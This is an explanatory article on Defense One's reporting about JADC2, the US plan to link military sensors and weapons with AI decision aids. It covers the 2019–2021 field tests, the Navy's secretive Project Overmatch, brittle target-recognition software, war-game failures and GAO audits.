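# Defense One's coverage of JADC2 and AI in military command and control

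## Defense One and the plan to connect every sensor and weapon

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the US Defense Department's plan to share data among all the military services, so that a sensor belonging to one service can guide a weapon belonging to another. Command and control (C2) is how commanders learn what is happening, decide what to do and direct their forces. The domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Officials expect artificial intelligence (AI) to sort the data and shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. Defense One, a US defense news site, has followed the plan since 2017, before it had its present name, and often calls it the "connect-everything" effort.

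### The outlet and its business

Atlantic Media launched Defense One in July 2013. In Defense One's *Letter from the Editor* (2013), the founding editor hoped to draw national security leaders, "influential professionals, stakeholders and citizens". The site's owner, GovExec, reported in *Award-Winning Journalists Tara Copp, Jacqueline Feldscher, Jen Hlad, and Caitlin Kenney* (2021) that 77 percent of readers worked for the executive branch, Congress or the military.

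GovExec, which owns Defense One, was once part of Atlantic Media. In March 2020 the private equity firm Growth Catalyst Partners and the media executive Peter Goldstone bought a controlling stake in GovExec, as Edwards reported in *Private Equity Firm, Media Vet Buy Controlling Stake* (2020).

Patrick Tucker, the science and technology editor, wrote the 2017 article that opens this story and later watched the Army's tests in the Arizona desert. Tara Copp joined as senior Pentagon correspondent in 2021. Her Defense One article *‘It Failed Miserably’* (2021) reported that US forces had lost a war game in which their network failed almost at once. Caitlin Kenney, hired at the same time as Copp, covered the Navy. By late 2023, Lauren Williams was covering defense IT, Audrey Decker the Air Force and Sam Skove the Army, according to GovExec's *Defense One Announces Promotions Across Editorial Team*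 (2023). Ben Watson, a former soldier, hosts the podcast.

The companies that would build JADC2 are also GovExec's customers. GovExec presents itself to them as an "engagement platform for companies serving the public sector". In *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023), it invited brands to buy "robust visibility in front of the defense audiences" through the site's anniversary events. Defense One runs sponsored items about products from Lockheed Martin, Leidos, Bell and General Atomics, and at least one on how to make JADC2 succeed.

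In *Connectivity at the Core*, for example, Mehta (2024) argued that JADC2 could stall because the Pentagon has no agreed definition of "resilient communications". He offered a five-point definition, with two points about radio waveforms that meet government standards. Mehta runs the communications business of L3Harris, which makes military radios. According to a note under the article, L3Harris paid for it and Defense One's editorial staff did not write it.

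GovExec's events site also distributed *Accelerating JADC2*, a paper in which the consulting firm Booz Allen calls the plan "transformative" and presents its own products as key to achieving it. In March 2023, GovExec and Booz Allen held a joint webcast, *Modernizing Combat and ISR Aircraft to Realize Distributed, Real-Time Sensing Grid Capabilities*. The speakers were an Air Force colonel and a Booz Allen executive. Booz Allen sponsored another webcast, on JADC2 itself, from GovExec's Government Business Council.

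Copp's war game story was bad news for the plan, and Tucker has said bluntly that much Silicon Valley technology would not survive a war with China, so it would be wrong to read the newsroom's work as more of the same. Its likelier weakness is dependence on officials. Many of the claims about JADC2 in Defense One's stories come from generals, admirals and civilian managers speaking at industry gatherings, where they have reason to sound confident and few listeners have reason to doubt them.

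### The 2017 article

Tucker described the idea at length in September 2017, in Defense One's *The Future the US Military is Constructing*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had recently written a new, classified National Military Strategy, and Tucker noticed that the service heads were describing very similar plans in public. They wanted to connect every aircraft, ship, tank and handheld device into what he called a nervous system "armed with the world's most sophisticated weaponry".

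General David Goldfein, then head of the Air Force, took his model from Tesla. When one Tesla hits a pothole, he told an Air Force audience, every self-driving Tesla behind it avoids the hole. He wanted to treat each aircraft as a node in a network, so that aircraft could share warnings of enemy jamming in the same way. The comparison leaves out that Tesla builds every car on its network and that nobody is trying to jam it. Tucker discussed the problem of incompatible equipment on Defense One's 2021 podcast explaining JADC2. He said the American services bought their equipment separately, from suppliers with proprietary data formats, and even the F-22 and F-35 fighters, which share a manufacturer, struggle to exchange data. China and Russia, he said, can simply order their suppliers to make equipment compatible.

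Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, was blunter: "I want to network everything to everything." He argued that cheap satellites and cameras were giving every country a good view of the battlefield, so the United States could no longer count on seeing more than its enemies. Countries would instead compete on how they used "that avalanche of data". This is the basic case for AI in the plan, since there is too much data for staffs to read.

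Richardson also claimed that progress from linking platforms would be "not exponential" but "factorial". The number of possible links between pairs of platforms grows with the square of the number of platforms, which is slower than exponential growth. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs among *n* platforms, so 10 platforms can have 45 links and 100 can have 4,950. A factorial gives the number of sequences in which platforms could act (about 3.6 million for ten of them), and most of those sequences are of no use to a commander.

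Tucker distinguished the plan from "network-centric warfare", a similar idea that had been popular in the military more than a decade earlier. The older idea was to bring several networks into operations more efficiently, while the new one was to connect all of them into a single web. He called the new plan larger "by orders of magnitude".

There were few working examples. The best was from the previous year, when, according to Tucker, a Marine Corps F-35B sent target data over an experimental link to a Navy destroyer, which shot down a drone with an SM-6 missile. Marines had also staged a beach assault in which robots, ships and satellites shared target information. These trials showed that selected machines could share data in a planned test, which is far short of connecting every sensor and weapon.

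Tucker wrote that Richardson's phrase sounded a bit like the start of the *Terminator* films, in which a contractor links the US arsenal to one artificial intelligence, Skynet, and it makes war on humanity. He noted that military leaders hate the comparison, and that official policy gave AI a supporting role and kept people at the top of the loop, "overseeing —or at least retaining veto power" over decisions to kill.

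That "or at least" joins two very different powers. An officer who must approve a strike can stop it by doing nothing, while one who has only a veto must notice the mistake and object in time. The network makes that harder because its purpose is to leave less time.

### Sense, make sense, act

Hoehn (2022), in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control*, a report for Congress's research service, described JADC2 as a concept for connecting the sensors of all the services into one network. Hoehn wrote that an Army network previously could not exchange data with a Navy or Air Force one. GAO (2025), the audit office that works for Congress, stressed that JADC2 is not a single system and depends on contributions from every service.

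The fullest public definition is in the Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022), which divides the work of a commander into three functions:

- To *sense* is to collect data from every domain and source, combine it and share it.
- To *make sense* is to analyze that data in order to understand the battlefield and predict what the enemy will do. The department expects AI to speed up this part in particular, with machines pulling data straight from the sensors.
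- To *act* is to decide and to get the decision to the forces that must carry it out.

The strategy also includes "mission command", under which junior commanders learn what their superior intends and may act on it when communications fail or there is no time to ask.

Each service has its own JADC2 program. The Army's is Project Convergence, a series of experiments, begun in 2020, in linking sensors, software and weapons. The Air Force's is the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), which started earlier. The Navy's is Project Overmatch, most of which is secret. On Defense One's podcast (2021), Watson said the direct answer to how Overmatch was supposed to work was classified. Admirals instead compared it to a smartphone, which switches between wifi and the mobile network without the user having to choose.

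The plan cannot work without a common data format, and the services disagreed about who should set it. Tucker reported on the explainer podcast that the Air Force expected to choose the format and that the Army hated the idea, because its soldiers would be the ones "faced with annihilation" if the network failed. The Navy sided with the Army.

The name was also in dispute. The Army wanted to add "Combined" to the front to include allies, and the Pentagon later adopted the longer form, CJADC2. Margie Palmieri, a senior Pentagon data and AI official, told Demarest (2023), in *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*, that the added letter signaled that the United States fights alongside its partners "all the time". The name was still current in April 2026, when The Watch published *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026).

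The programs share a promise of speed. Hoehn recorded officials' argument that commanders will have to decide within hours, minutes or even seconds, while the present process takes days. That baseline deserves some suspicion, because the "days" come from planned air operations, which staffs prepare 72 to 96 hours ahead. Watson, who had served in an operations center in Afghanistan, objected on the podcast that when troops were under fire "everything was working very quickly". Tucker answered that it depends on the target. Claims about time saved therefore mean little unless readers know which kind of strike is the baseline.

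### One strike, step by step

The kill chain is the military's name for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. A decision aid is software that sorts data and proposes options to a commander, who then chooses. Defense One's *AI-Powered Tools for Commanders Are a Top Priority for ‘Connect-Everything’ Effort* (2021) reports that the Pentagon's data office made decision aids one of its first investments for JADC2. Clark Cully, then the office's acting deputy chief, warned that the aids would first require much work to gather and standardize data.

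An invented strike on a missile launcher shows how the parts fit:

1. A drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher and sends the pictures to a ground station. No AI is needed yet. If jamming cuts the radio link, the chain stops here, unless the drone can recognize the launcher by itself and wait for a gap in the jamming.
2. Software labels the object as a launcher and fixes its position. This is where AI first enters, and it can fail with every link intact. Major General Angela Cadwell of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defense command, said on the explainer podcast that her radars were picking up drones while the older software behind them missed them, because it "were looking for a threat from the 80s".
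3. A decision aid ranks the weapons that could hit the launcher. Pentagon officials compare this step with Uber, whose software matches a rider to a driver by distance and travel time. A broken link does quieter damage here. If a nearby destroyer cannot report its position, or reports it in a format the software cannot read, the ship drops off the list and the officer still receives a tidy ranking.
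4. An officer looks at the ranking and approves the first choice, picks another or refuses. This is the one point in the chain where a person decides whether to strike. If the officer is out of contact, the strike waits, or a junior commander goes ahead under mission command.
5. A rocket battery receives the coordinates and its crew fires. If the order does not get through, someone must pass the target to another weapon.
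6. The drone looks again to see whether the launcher is destroyed, using the same radio link as in step 1.

The time from the first step to the fifth is called the sensor-to-shooter time, and it is the figure officials most like to quote. It does not measure whether the label in step 2 was right.

Generals want to deal with the broken links by adding more links. General James McConville, then head of the Army, said on the podcast that the services now talked of "kill webs" rather than kill chains, with several sensors and several weapons available for each target. Tucker pointed out that drones and stealth aircraft deep in enemy territory must transmit very little to stay hidden, so they can hardly use the network the plan depends on.

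Accounts differ on step 4. Breaking Defense (2024) described the Joint Fires Network, later software for the same job, as recommending who should shoot at what and leaving commanders to approve or change the recommendations. But when Tucker described a very similar strike to listeners in 2021, he said the switch from one weapon to the next happened "automatically" and did not mention approval. Booz Allen's paper opens with a scenario in which a commander approves a recommendation, but later states that "most decisions can be automated".

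The Pentagon's own strategy is compatible with either reading. In it, the Pentagon expects AI to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", meaning permission granted in advance to act when a certain event occurs. An officer working under such an authority would only confirm that the strike on the launcher fits the permission, rather than weigh the strike afresh. The department gave no example of such an authority, so it is unclear whether a strike like this could qualify.

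## Tests of AI-assisted targeting and battle management, 2019 to 2021

### Mock cruise missiles over Florida and New Mexico

The Air Force tested its part of the plan first. It practiced defending the United States against a cruise missile for three days in December 2019 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Bousie and Pope acknowledged in *Military conducts first test of Advanced Battle Management System*, the Air Force's own account, that until that week the idea had existed largely as PowerPoint slides and an animation. In the test, target drones converted from old F-16 fighters stood in for the missile. When sensors detected one, new software and radios passed the warning to a Navy destroyer in the Gulf of Mexico, Air Force and Navy fighters, an Army rocket unit and special forces on the ground.

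Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, counted 26 of 28 technologies as successes, but the standard was low. C4ISRNET's *The Air Force tested its Advanced Battle Management System* described it as "some semblance of functionality", and the Air Force's chief architect, Preston Dunlap, was happy "even with 10 percent solutions". The F-22 and F-35 exchanged data only through a rig of radios on the ground below them. Operators failed to connect a team of robot patrol dogs. Accounts of that week barely mention AI, and Bousie and Pope treat it as something the network would support later.

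In Breaking Defense's *ABMS Demo Proves AI Chops For C2*, a planner at Northern Command (NORTHCOM), which defends the US homeland, recalled feedback from officers that the first test had given them awareness of the battle but no way to direct anyone in it.

The second test, which ended on September 3, 2020, added weapons. In the test's scenario, a confrontation with Russia escalated to cyberattacks, then jamming and laser attacks on American satellites, and finally six cruise missiles aimed at the United States. Six target drones over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico stood in for the missiles. About 60 data feeds, including some from Army radars, acoustic sensors and new camera towers, went to a cloud service, and commanders viewed the combined data on large screens and tablets. An Army howitzer then shot down one of the drones with a hypervelocity projectile, a small round that can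 fly at five times the speed of sound. Roper said the kill chain took "seconds, not minutes", but did not specify when the timing started or stopped. He declined to say whether the defenders had stopped all six missiles, according to Defense News' *Behind the scenes of the US Air Force's second test*.

The AI did best at recognizing the threat. Software from Anduril, a defense start-up, merged radar and camera data into single objects, classified them as cruise missiles and alerted a person. General Glen VanHerck, the head of NORTHCOM, said the system's confidence rose as it took in more data on the threat. "I am not a skeptic after watching today," he told reporters. The tools that proposed courses of action to commanders did worse. Roper said they needed more work and that he "would not give it the check box", although he said VanHerck would happily have taken them as they were. The Air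 Force returned to that problem in 2025. Anduril's strategy chief, Chris Brose, said his company was still building software to recommend a weapon for each target.

VanHerck's change of mind is weak evidence that the software deserved his trust. Roper wanted to flood the participants with what he called a "dizzying array of information" in Pope's *Advanced Battle Management System field test brings Joint Force together*, and he said this compelled commanders to trust the AI. They trusted it in a scripted test, against six drones that everyone expected.

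The network was less reliable than the software. Links between the four test ranges dropped out all day, partly because of the weather. In the days before the test, some feeds had reached the control center five minutes late, because security takes priority over speed on the military's secret-level network. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometers an hour covers about 67 kilometers in five minutes.

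Defense One's *The Air Force's 'Connect Everything' Project Just Had a Big Success* (2020) mentioned none of these problems. It drew on a statement from Roper, an email from a spokesperson and an industry webinar. Breaking Defense and Defense News learned of the failures from Roper's briefing for reporters. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall ended this series of tests in 2021, largely because of its cost.

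### Yuma, 2020: how FIRESTORM chose a weapon

Three weeks after the Air Force's second test, the Army took more of a risk by inviting reporters to Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona to watch the first Project Convergence live.

The demonstrations, on September 21 and 23, followed six weeks of preparation in which engineers rewrote code every night. General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, which ran the event, said the Army had started with much more technology than it showed and deliberately picked what was ready. The scenario was a land invasion in 2035. Mock-ups served as targets, and existing helicopters and vehicles stood in for future ones. The U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (2020) described a format of two sensors, two shooters and two targets.

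That format made the matching problem small. There are only two ways to give each of two weapons its own target, and the number of ways grows factorially as more weapons and targets are added.

C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one shot from start to finish. Low-orbit satellites photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state, more than a thousand miles away. An AI system there called Prometheus combined the data and picked out targets. An official said its accuracy was still improving. Operators sometimes sent a drone to confirm the targets, which then appeared on a digital map in Yuma.

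FIRESTORM, short for "FIRES Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations", worked inside that map. The software recommended a weapon for each new target based on the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the number of other threats. The accounts from Yuma do not explain how it weighed these factors. It also kept two weapons from firing at the same target, which operators otherwise had to sort out by phone. For the satellite's target, it recommended a long-range howitzer. Operators approved the choice with a few clicks, and the howitzer fired at the target from 40 kilometers away.

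Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the demonstrations, said a person approved every strike. In the satellite example, the military newspaper Stars and Stripes noted, that person "finally became involved" only after the software had identified the target, given it priority and chosen the gun. Defense One's reporter also watched, and its sister site Government Executive ran the story as *Inside the Army's Fearless, Messy, Networked Warfare Experiment* (2020). In the story's description of the last phase, FIRESTORM "issued orders" for mortar fire, with no mention of approval. Murray and Hagner, a member of his staff, wrote in *Project Convergence* that before anyone settled where a person should stand in the loop, "we first need to prove that we can develop the loop".

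### What the 20 seconds measured

The best-known claim from Yuma is that AI cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, a factor of 60. Other accounts of the same event give different figures:

| Account | Before | After | Times faster | Where the count ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4ISRNET | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | 60 | Order to fire |
| Murray and Hagner | 10 to 20 minutes | Under 30 seconds | More than 20 to 40 | Not defined |
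| Government Executive | 15 minutes | Under 1 minute | More than 15 | Target hit |

C4ISRNET gives the clearest definition, in which timing ran from the collection of sensor data to the order to engage and excluded the firing and flight of the shell. Officials added that the result depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays the data passed through. None of the three accounts gives an average or the number of runs behind its figure.

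If the one-minute figure includes the time until the shell hit, it can't be right for the longest shots. The howitzer struck one target 56 kilometers away. Even with no time spent finding the target, a shell would have to average more than 930 meters a second, nearly three times the speed of sound, to get there within a minute. C4ISRNET reported that on the 40-kilometer shot, the whole process up to the order to fire took less time than the shell's flight.

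The 20 seconds have to cover an officer's approval as well as everything the software and the network do, which leaves the officer a few seconds to look at the target.

The shooting went less smoothly. Roque (2020), who watched for the defense publication Janes, thought the Army had "seemingly achieved" its 20-second goal but saw multiple misfires. Tension rose in the command post, and people began to ask whether the network was the single point of failure. Government Executive described one likely case, in which a drone passed target data to another drone that tried to drop a glide bomb. The link between the drones failed briefly. It was unclear whether the bomb had left the aircraft, but the target survived. Video taken after several other strikes showed the targets still standing.

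Murray said the misses really didn't matter, because the ability to see, decide and act first had worked. That is partly fair for an experiment with unfinished weapons. But a lost link is a failure of the network, which the experiment was meant to test, and Coffman volunteered that the target-recognition software was "brittle" and needed more training, especially for use while moving over rough ground. The 20-second figure doesn't account for these problems, because the timing stopped before any weapon could miss.

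FIRESTORM was a prototype, and the Army's second-ranking general, Joseph Martin, did not expect to see such technology with ordinary units during his career.

### Yuma, 2021: what worked and what didn't

Lieutenant General James Richardson of Army Futures Command acknowledged that the Army's first experiment, in 2020, had been less than perfect, according to Defense One's *The Biggest Lesson from the Army's Connect-Everything Experiment* (2021). Before the second experiment, testers ran the first experiment's data through a laboratory at Aberdeen Proving Ground for three weeks in August 2021 to see how well the sensors and weapons connected to one another. Ordinary weapons tests check only whether each item works by itself.

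The November 2021 event included 110 technologies and was three times the size of the 2020 event. Paratroopers tried equipment that mostly scientists had handled the year before. Tucker reviewed the results in Defense One's *What Worked, What Didn't at Army's Second Connect-Everything Experiment* (2021). The robots were the clearest advance. Four ground vehicles and two tethered drones could work out how to search an assigned area and report threats with almost no human control, though so far only by day.

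A less showy success that may have mattered more came from a team the Joint Staff sent to find out why the services could not read each other's messages. The team found that the services all used the same standard formats but filled them in differently, and that adding three fields would let everyone use the formats in the same way.

The robots navigated by GPS and by LIDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. This was a problem because an enemy can see the laser. "It lights me up like a Christmas tree," said Colonel Andre Abadie, who led the planning. The shared picture was also unfinished, and Murray said a commander who wanted to see what all the services saw would need about four screens.

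The most useful test took place before the visitors arrived. Over five days the Army ran seven scenarios based on a war with China, and for each scenario it spent one day with the network under electronic attack. Tucker said on Defense One's podcast that when he asked how that day had gone, officials all told him they had learned a lot. One colonel said that making radio links harder to jam could reduce their range or capacity. The Army gave Tucker no figure for how much the attacks slowed the kill chain, so nothing from 2021 shows whether it could still take 20 seconds under jamming. Tucker judged the event "pretty much a success", but reminded listeners that there is a limit to how badly a staged shoot can go.

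The series continued in July 2026, when thousands of troops tried more than 90 technologies at Fort Irwin, California, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). The technologies included a version of Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's current program to replace its command software and network.

### Project Overmatch behind closed doors

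According to the U.S. Navy, Admiral Mike Gilday, then its head, set up Project Overmatch on October 1, 2020, to build a "network of networks" for crewed and uncrewed ships. The Navy invited no observers, and C4ISRNET's *Navy dramatically increases funding for secretive Project Overmatch* called the project by far the most secretive of the three service programs.

Defense One's November 2021 podcast shows how little a reporter covering the project could learn about it. Kenney had asked Gilday about it that week. She reported that it was his second priority, after new ballistic missile submarines, that a fourth round of network tests was about to begin, and that he hoped to equip a carrier strike group by early 2023. Gilday had said a month or two earlier that the work was not where he wanted it, and now called himself cautious but very optimistic. Kenney had no test results to help her judge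 either statement. She worried that adding drones and sensors would overload the Navy's network, as too many devices overload home wifi.

The only cost figure she and Watson had was nearly $6 billion for the Navy's whole information warfare portfolio. Overmatch itself received $226 million in fiscal 2023, less than 4 percent of that.

Few further details became public in the next few years. Defense News reported in *Navy working with services on data but Project Overmatch details remain scarce* (2022) that Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner refused to discuss progress at a conference that April because "our goal is to not make the adversaries' job easier". The first trials at sea began off California in 2023 with the eight ships of the *Carl Vinson* carrier strike group. Gilday told Defense Daily that the trials were on schedule but would not say where the system would go next. Later that year,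 the Navy had installed it on three strike groups and was sending them software updates over the air, according to Demarest's *Overmatch networking now installed on 3 carrier strike groups*.

In March 2024 the Navy also withheld its fiscal 2025 budget request for Project Overmatch as too sensitive, although it had published its requests for earlier years. Demarest (2024), in *Project Overmatch budget details too sensitive to share, Navy says*, noted that it was not clear what had changed.

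The allies have seen more of Project Overmatch than the public has. The project is run by NAVWAR, a Navy command, which lets Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand place staff on the team under a formal agreement. Their officers spent two weeks in San Diego in September 2025 planning a shared network for a large Pacific exercise in 2026, according to NAVWAR's *Project Overmatch and Five Eyes Coalition Partners Strengthen Ties* (2025).

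Chen (2026) reported in *Anticipating the Future Fight*, a Navy article, that more than 80 ships were deploying with Overmatch technology by January 2026. Chen also quoted Commander Rebecca Adams, who named "the lack of robust training" as a risk of installing systems so fast. Her team had trained 590 sailors on five systems. Marine Colonel Craig Clarkson took over as program manager in June 2026, according to Go (2026) in *New Program Manager takes over Project Overmatch*.

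So the public can count ships and sailors but has no measure of whether the network works. Admiral James Kilby told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the system finds the quickest way to send each message, and that this makes him "more lethal". Outsiders cannot check this without knowing how long messages took before and after the system was introduced, or how many got through jamming. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), whose auditors read classified documents, found that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress across the plan, including Overmatch. At Yuma, by contrast, reporters could compare the Army's claim of speed with the targets that were still standing.

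### Finding where the algorithms fail

In February 2021, between the two Yuma events, Pentagon officials explained how they planned to make decision aids reliable. Defense One reported that Clark Cully expected gathering and standardizing data, and connecting the analytic software that different organizations had built for themselves, to take much of 2021 and 2022. Confusion over message formats at Yuma that November shows why standard data had to come first, since a program trained on one service's conventions will misread another's.

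Cully said engineers could "barrage" an algorithm with synthetic data (artificial examples) until they had mapped the conditions in which it performed well. Commanders would then get rules limiting its use to those conditions. The method's weakness is that it maps only the conditions testers think to generate. Jane Pinelis, who led testing at the Pentagon's AI center, said her staff had spent much of 2020 just working out what to test. Their list included the algorithm on its own, how people worked with it, and how it behaved after deployment.

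In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an Air Force experiment with a target-recognition program in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", but its confidence stayed at 90 percent.

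A person can recognize the same missile from the side or from above, but a recognition program has only the patterns in its training images. Images taken from an oblique angle show the missile's height and profile. From overhead, both are barely visible, and the remaining outline might look like a fuel truck's. The test changed the number of missiles as well as the angle, so it can't show how much of the drop each change caused. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, uses the term "brittleness" for this kind of failure, in which an algorithm cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. More training images would help, but Chinese and Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians are.

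Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. That explains the program's wrong answers better than its confidence in them. A program's confidence score measures how well an image fits the patterns it has learned, and the score can be high even for an image unlike anything in the training set. Engineers can test separately for high scores on unfamiliar images. The 25 percent figure comes from one experimental program in 2021 and does not show how accurate military software is in 2026.

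Suppose such a program reports 100 detections, each with 90 percent confidence, but only 25 are real missiles and the other 75 are mistakes. An officer who believes the scores expects 90 missiles and 10 mistakes. If the unit has a person check only detections scored below 80 percent, nobody checks any of the 100, and all 75 mistakes go forward as targets. If the program had been just as inaccurate but had reported 25 percent confidence, the same rule would have sent every detection to a person.

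Errors are a bigger problem at higher speed because the team has less time to check each detection. At 20 minutes per target, one team handles three detections an hour, about two of them wrong, and has time to look again at each. At 20 seconds per target, it gets through all 100 in 33 minutes. If a drone needs five minutes to confirm one target, confirming all 100 takes more than eight hours, so a commander who wants to keep the speed must use the confidence score to choose which ones to check. Operators at Yuma sometimes sent a drone to confirm a target that Prometheus had found, but it is unclear whether the 20 seconds included those flights.

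## Vulnerable networks, rising costs and a first working version, 2021 to 2024

### The war game of October 2020

In October 2020, a month after the first Project Convergence, the Pentagon's side in a classified war game lost access to its networks almost immediately. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the game to a defense industry audience in July 2021, and Copp reported his remarks for Defense One.

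The Pentagon would not name the game, but a defense official said one scenario was a battle for Taiwan. Hyten said the red team, which played the enemy, had studied American methods for 20 years and "just ran rings around us". The game tested a new Joint Warfighting Concept, which set out how the services should fight together but still relied on old habits. The blue team grouped its ships and aircraft so they could protect one another, which made them easy targets for long-range missiles. It also expected information to be available everywhere, as it had been since the first Gulf War. The loss of the network was therefore only one reason for the defeat. Copp does not explain how the red team took the network down.

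Hyten concluded that forces must spread out to survive but still fire together, which he called "a virtual aggregation". He sent the services four directives, on supply under attack, joint fires, JADC2 and information advantage. The JADC2 directive called for always-on, hackerproof networks and a "combat cloud" from which forces could get any information at any time and place. He wanted the military ready to fight this way by 2030, with many of the weapons it already had. He admitted that the joint fires directive was "aspirational" and "unbelievably difficult to do".

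Hyten's remedy for losing the network would make the forces depend on it more than before, because ships hundreds of kilometers apart cannot fall back on short-range radio or signal lamps as ships in one formation can. The remedy therefore works only if the next network is much harder to break.

### Simpler weapons or freer commanders

*The Pentagon Needs a Strategy That Does Not Hinge on Fragile Networks*, a Defense One opinion piece from August 2021, raised much the same objection. It accused Hyten of wanting to "double down on its biggest point of failure" and argued that everything connected to a network gives hackers another way in. In January 2021, for example, some 40 civilian and military hackers working for the Army had found 238 vulnerabilities, 102 of them critical. The piece recommended that the Pentagon buy the simplest tool for each job and keep it off the network where possible.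 It praised the Second World War Jeep as such a tool and described how hackers took over a modern Jeep through its cellular connection. It still supported keeping military networks, because command centers would struggle to coordinate without them.

The piece also changed an important fact by saying that the enemy "gained control" of the American networks, when Copp had reported only that the blue team lost access. Jamming a network is enough to cut off access, but an enemy who controls it can read orders or send false ones. The piece's examples of stolen passwords and hacked cars fit that kind of control, but no public evidence shows that it happened in the game. The game could not prove a case against networks in particular either, because the blue team was also predictable and bunched together. Simple weapons have limits in the Pacific too, since a missile that flies far beyond the horizon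 of the ship that launches it needs target data from another source.

*Confronting Chaos* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advised the Pentagon to give up on connecting every sensor to every shooter. It recommended treating network disruption as normal and connecting "enough sensors to enough shooters" to fight through it.

Clark and Patt argued in *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command* that the chain of command should change with whatever communications survive. The Pentagon, they said, instead decides who should command whom and then tries to build a network to support that arrangement. Under their proposal, software would show field commanders which units they could still reach, and the commanders would lead those units, making mission command the normal way of fighting instead of the fallback. Decision aids would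 then propose plans by adapting "playbooks" from earlier operations, real or simulated, because planning from scratch each time would take too long.

The appeal of a nearby commander is that orders cross fewer radio links, so jamming is less likely to stop them. Suppose jamming leaves each link working half the time, independently of the others. An order from a commander one link away would get through half the time, while an order that has to cross four links would get through one time in 16.

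Clark and Patt also thought that many junior commanders making their own choices would be harder to predict. The war game supports this view, since Hyten complained that the red team "knew exactly what we're going to do before we did it". But dispersed decisions are harder to coordinate. Two commanders who cannot reach each other may fire at the same launcher, which is the waste that FIRESTORM prevented at Yuma. Playbooks could also fail if the enemy does something that no earlier operation or simulation included.

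### Tight budgets and a canceled cloud

Officials were worried about money before anyone outside the Pentagon knew of the war game. In May 2021 Defense One began a series on JADC2 with *Will 2021 Be the Year JADC2 Takes Off?* The article quoted Deborah Woods, who bought communications equipment for special operations forces, on a $200 million cut. Her office had spent $940 million the year before, about 60 percent of it on operations and maintenance. If she protected that share, the cut would take more than half of the money for everything else, including research. Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, who led JADC2 for the Joint Chiefs, had warned in April that tight budgets might slow the experiments.

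The Air Force had the same trouble. General Arnold Bunch told reporters in June 2021 that ABMS had lost some of its funding and that the service had canceled a demonstration, according to an account published by George Washington University. The Air Force planned to deliver equipment in small increments, starting with a communications gateway for KC-46 tankers that would let F-22 and F-35 fighters share data. In the 2019 test, sharing data between the fighters had required a rig of radios on the ground.

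The series opener cited one pandemic project as proof that JADC2 was realistic. NORTHCOM had combined data from several services and used machine learning to send protective equipment where people needed it most. The result was useful, but the project did not face network jamming or attacks on its deliveries.

AI on this scale also needed computing infrastructure. The Pentagon wanted a single commercial cloud for the whole department, where machine learning programs could process large streams of data. In October 2019 it awarded Microsoft the contract, called the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI). The $10 billion deal faced legal challenges from the start, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*. The Pentagon canceled JEDI on July 6, 2021, less than three weeks before Hyten described his combat cloud.

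The replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, was to use several companies and serve users from the United States to units at the front, at all three levels of security classification. Officials named JADC2 among its purposes and expected to award the contracts by April 2022, according to the Air Force Sustainment Center. ITPro's *Pentagon delays awarding JWCC contract until December* reported that officials later postponed the awards to December and put their value at up to $9 billion. By that schedule, the cloud that JADC2's AI needed would come more than three years after the first award, and a unit that had lost its radio links still could not have reached it.

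### The Air Force's missing plan

GAO had questioned the purpose of ABMS since April 2020, between the two field tests. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2020) found that the Air Force was still deciding which weapon systems would belong to the network. According to Defense One's report on the audit, published on its sister site as *What's Wrong With the Air Force's 'Connect Everything' Project*, the Air Force had received $172 million and asked for another $302 million for fiscal 2021, without a cost estimate, a schedule or a plan for getting the technology ready. C4ISRNet (2020) gave a lower total, $300 million in spending through fiscal 2021. Neither account explains the difference.

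The Air Force split the work on ABMS into contracts of four to six months to attract new companies and avoid dependence on one supplier, and it did not register ABMS as a single major program. Officials at first told GAO that this excused them from filing detailed plans. GAO warned that nobody, including the chief architect, was sure who had the authority to award contracts or direct the work.

A contractor on the project told Defense One that the Air Force did not know "even what success looks like". The article compared ABMS with a late-1990s attempt to build shared planning software for air operations, which had run into costly setbacks. A 2007 review of that program blamed officials who had a "utopian vision" of a single system and no requirements from the people who would operate it.

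The Pentagon accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. But the Air Force's top general told reporters that the audit lacked classified information and was out of date when it appeared, according to an article reposted on RallyPoint. That may be true of the technology, but it is a weak defense of the planning, because the Air Force had seen GAO's findings and then sent a draft plan that still left out the overall capabilities, cost and schedule.

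GAO reported again in January 2023 and credited the Air Force with better planning documents, new leadership and a group of companies to help define the network. But it also found that ABMS "has not delivered any capabilities to date", according to Defense One's *Air Force 'Needs to Do More' to Address JADC2 Concerns, GAO Says* (2023). The field tests had brought down a drone but had not given ordinary units a finished system. GAO also found that the Pentagon as a whole had not yet settled which existing systems would contribute to JADC2 or what the entire effort would cost.

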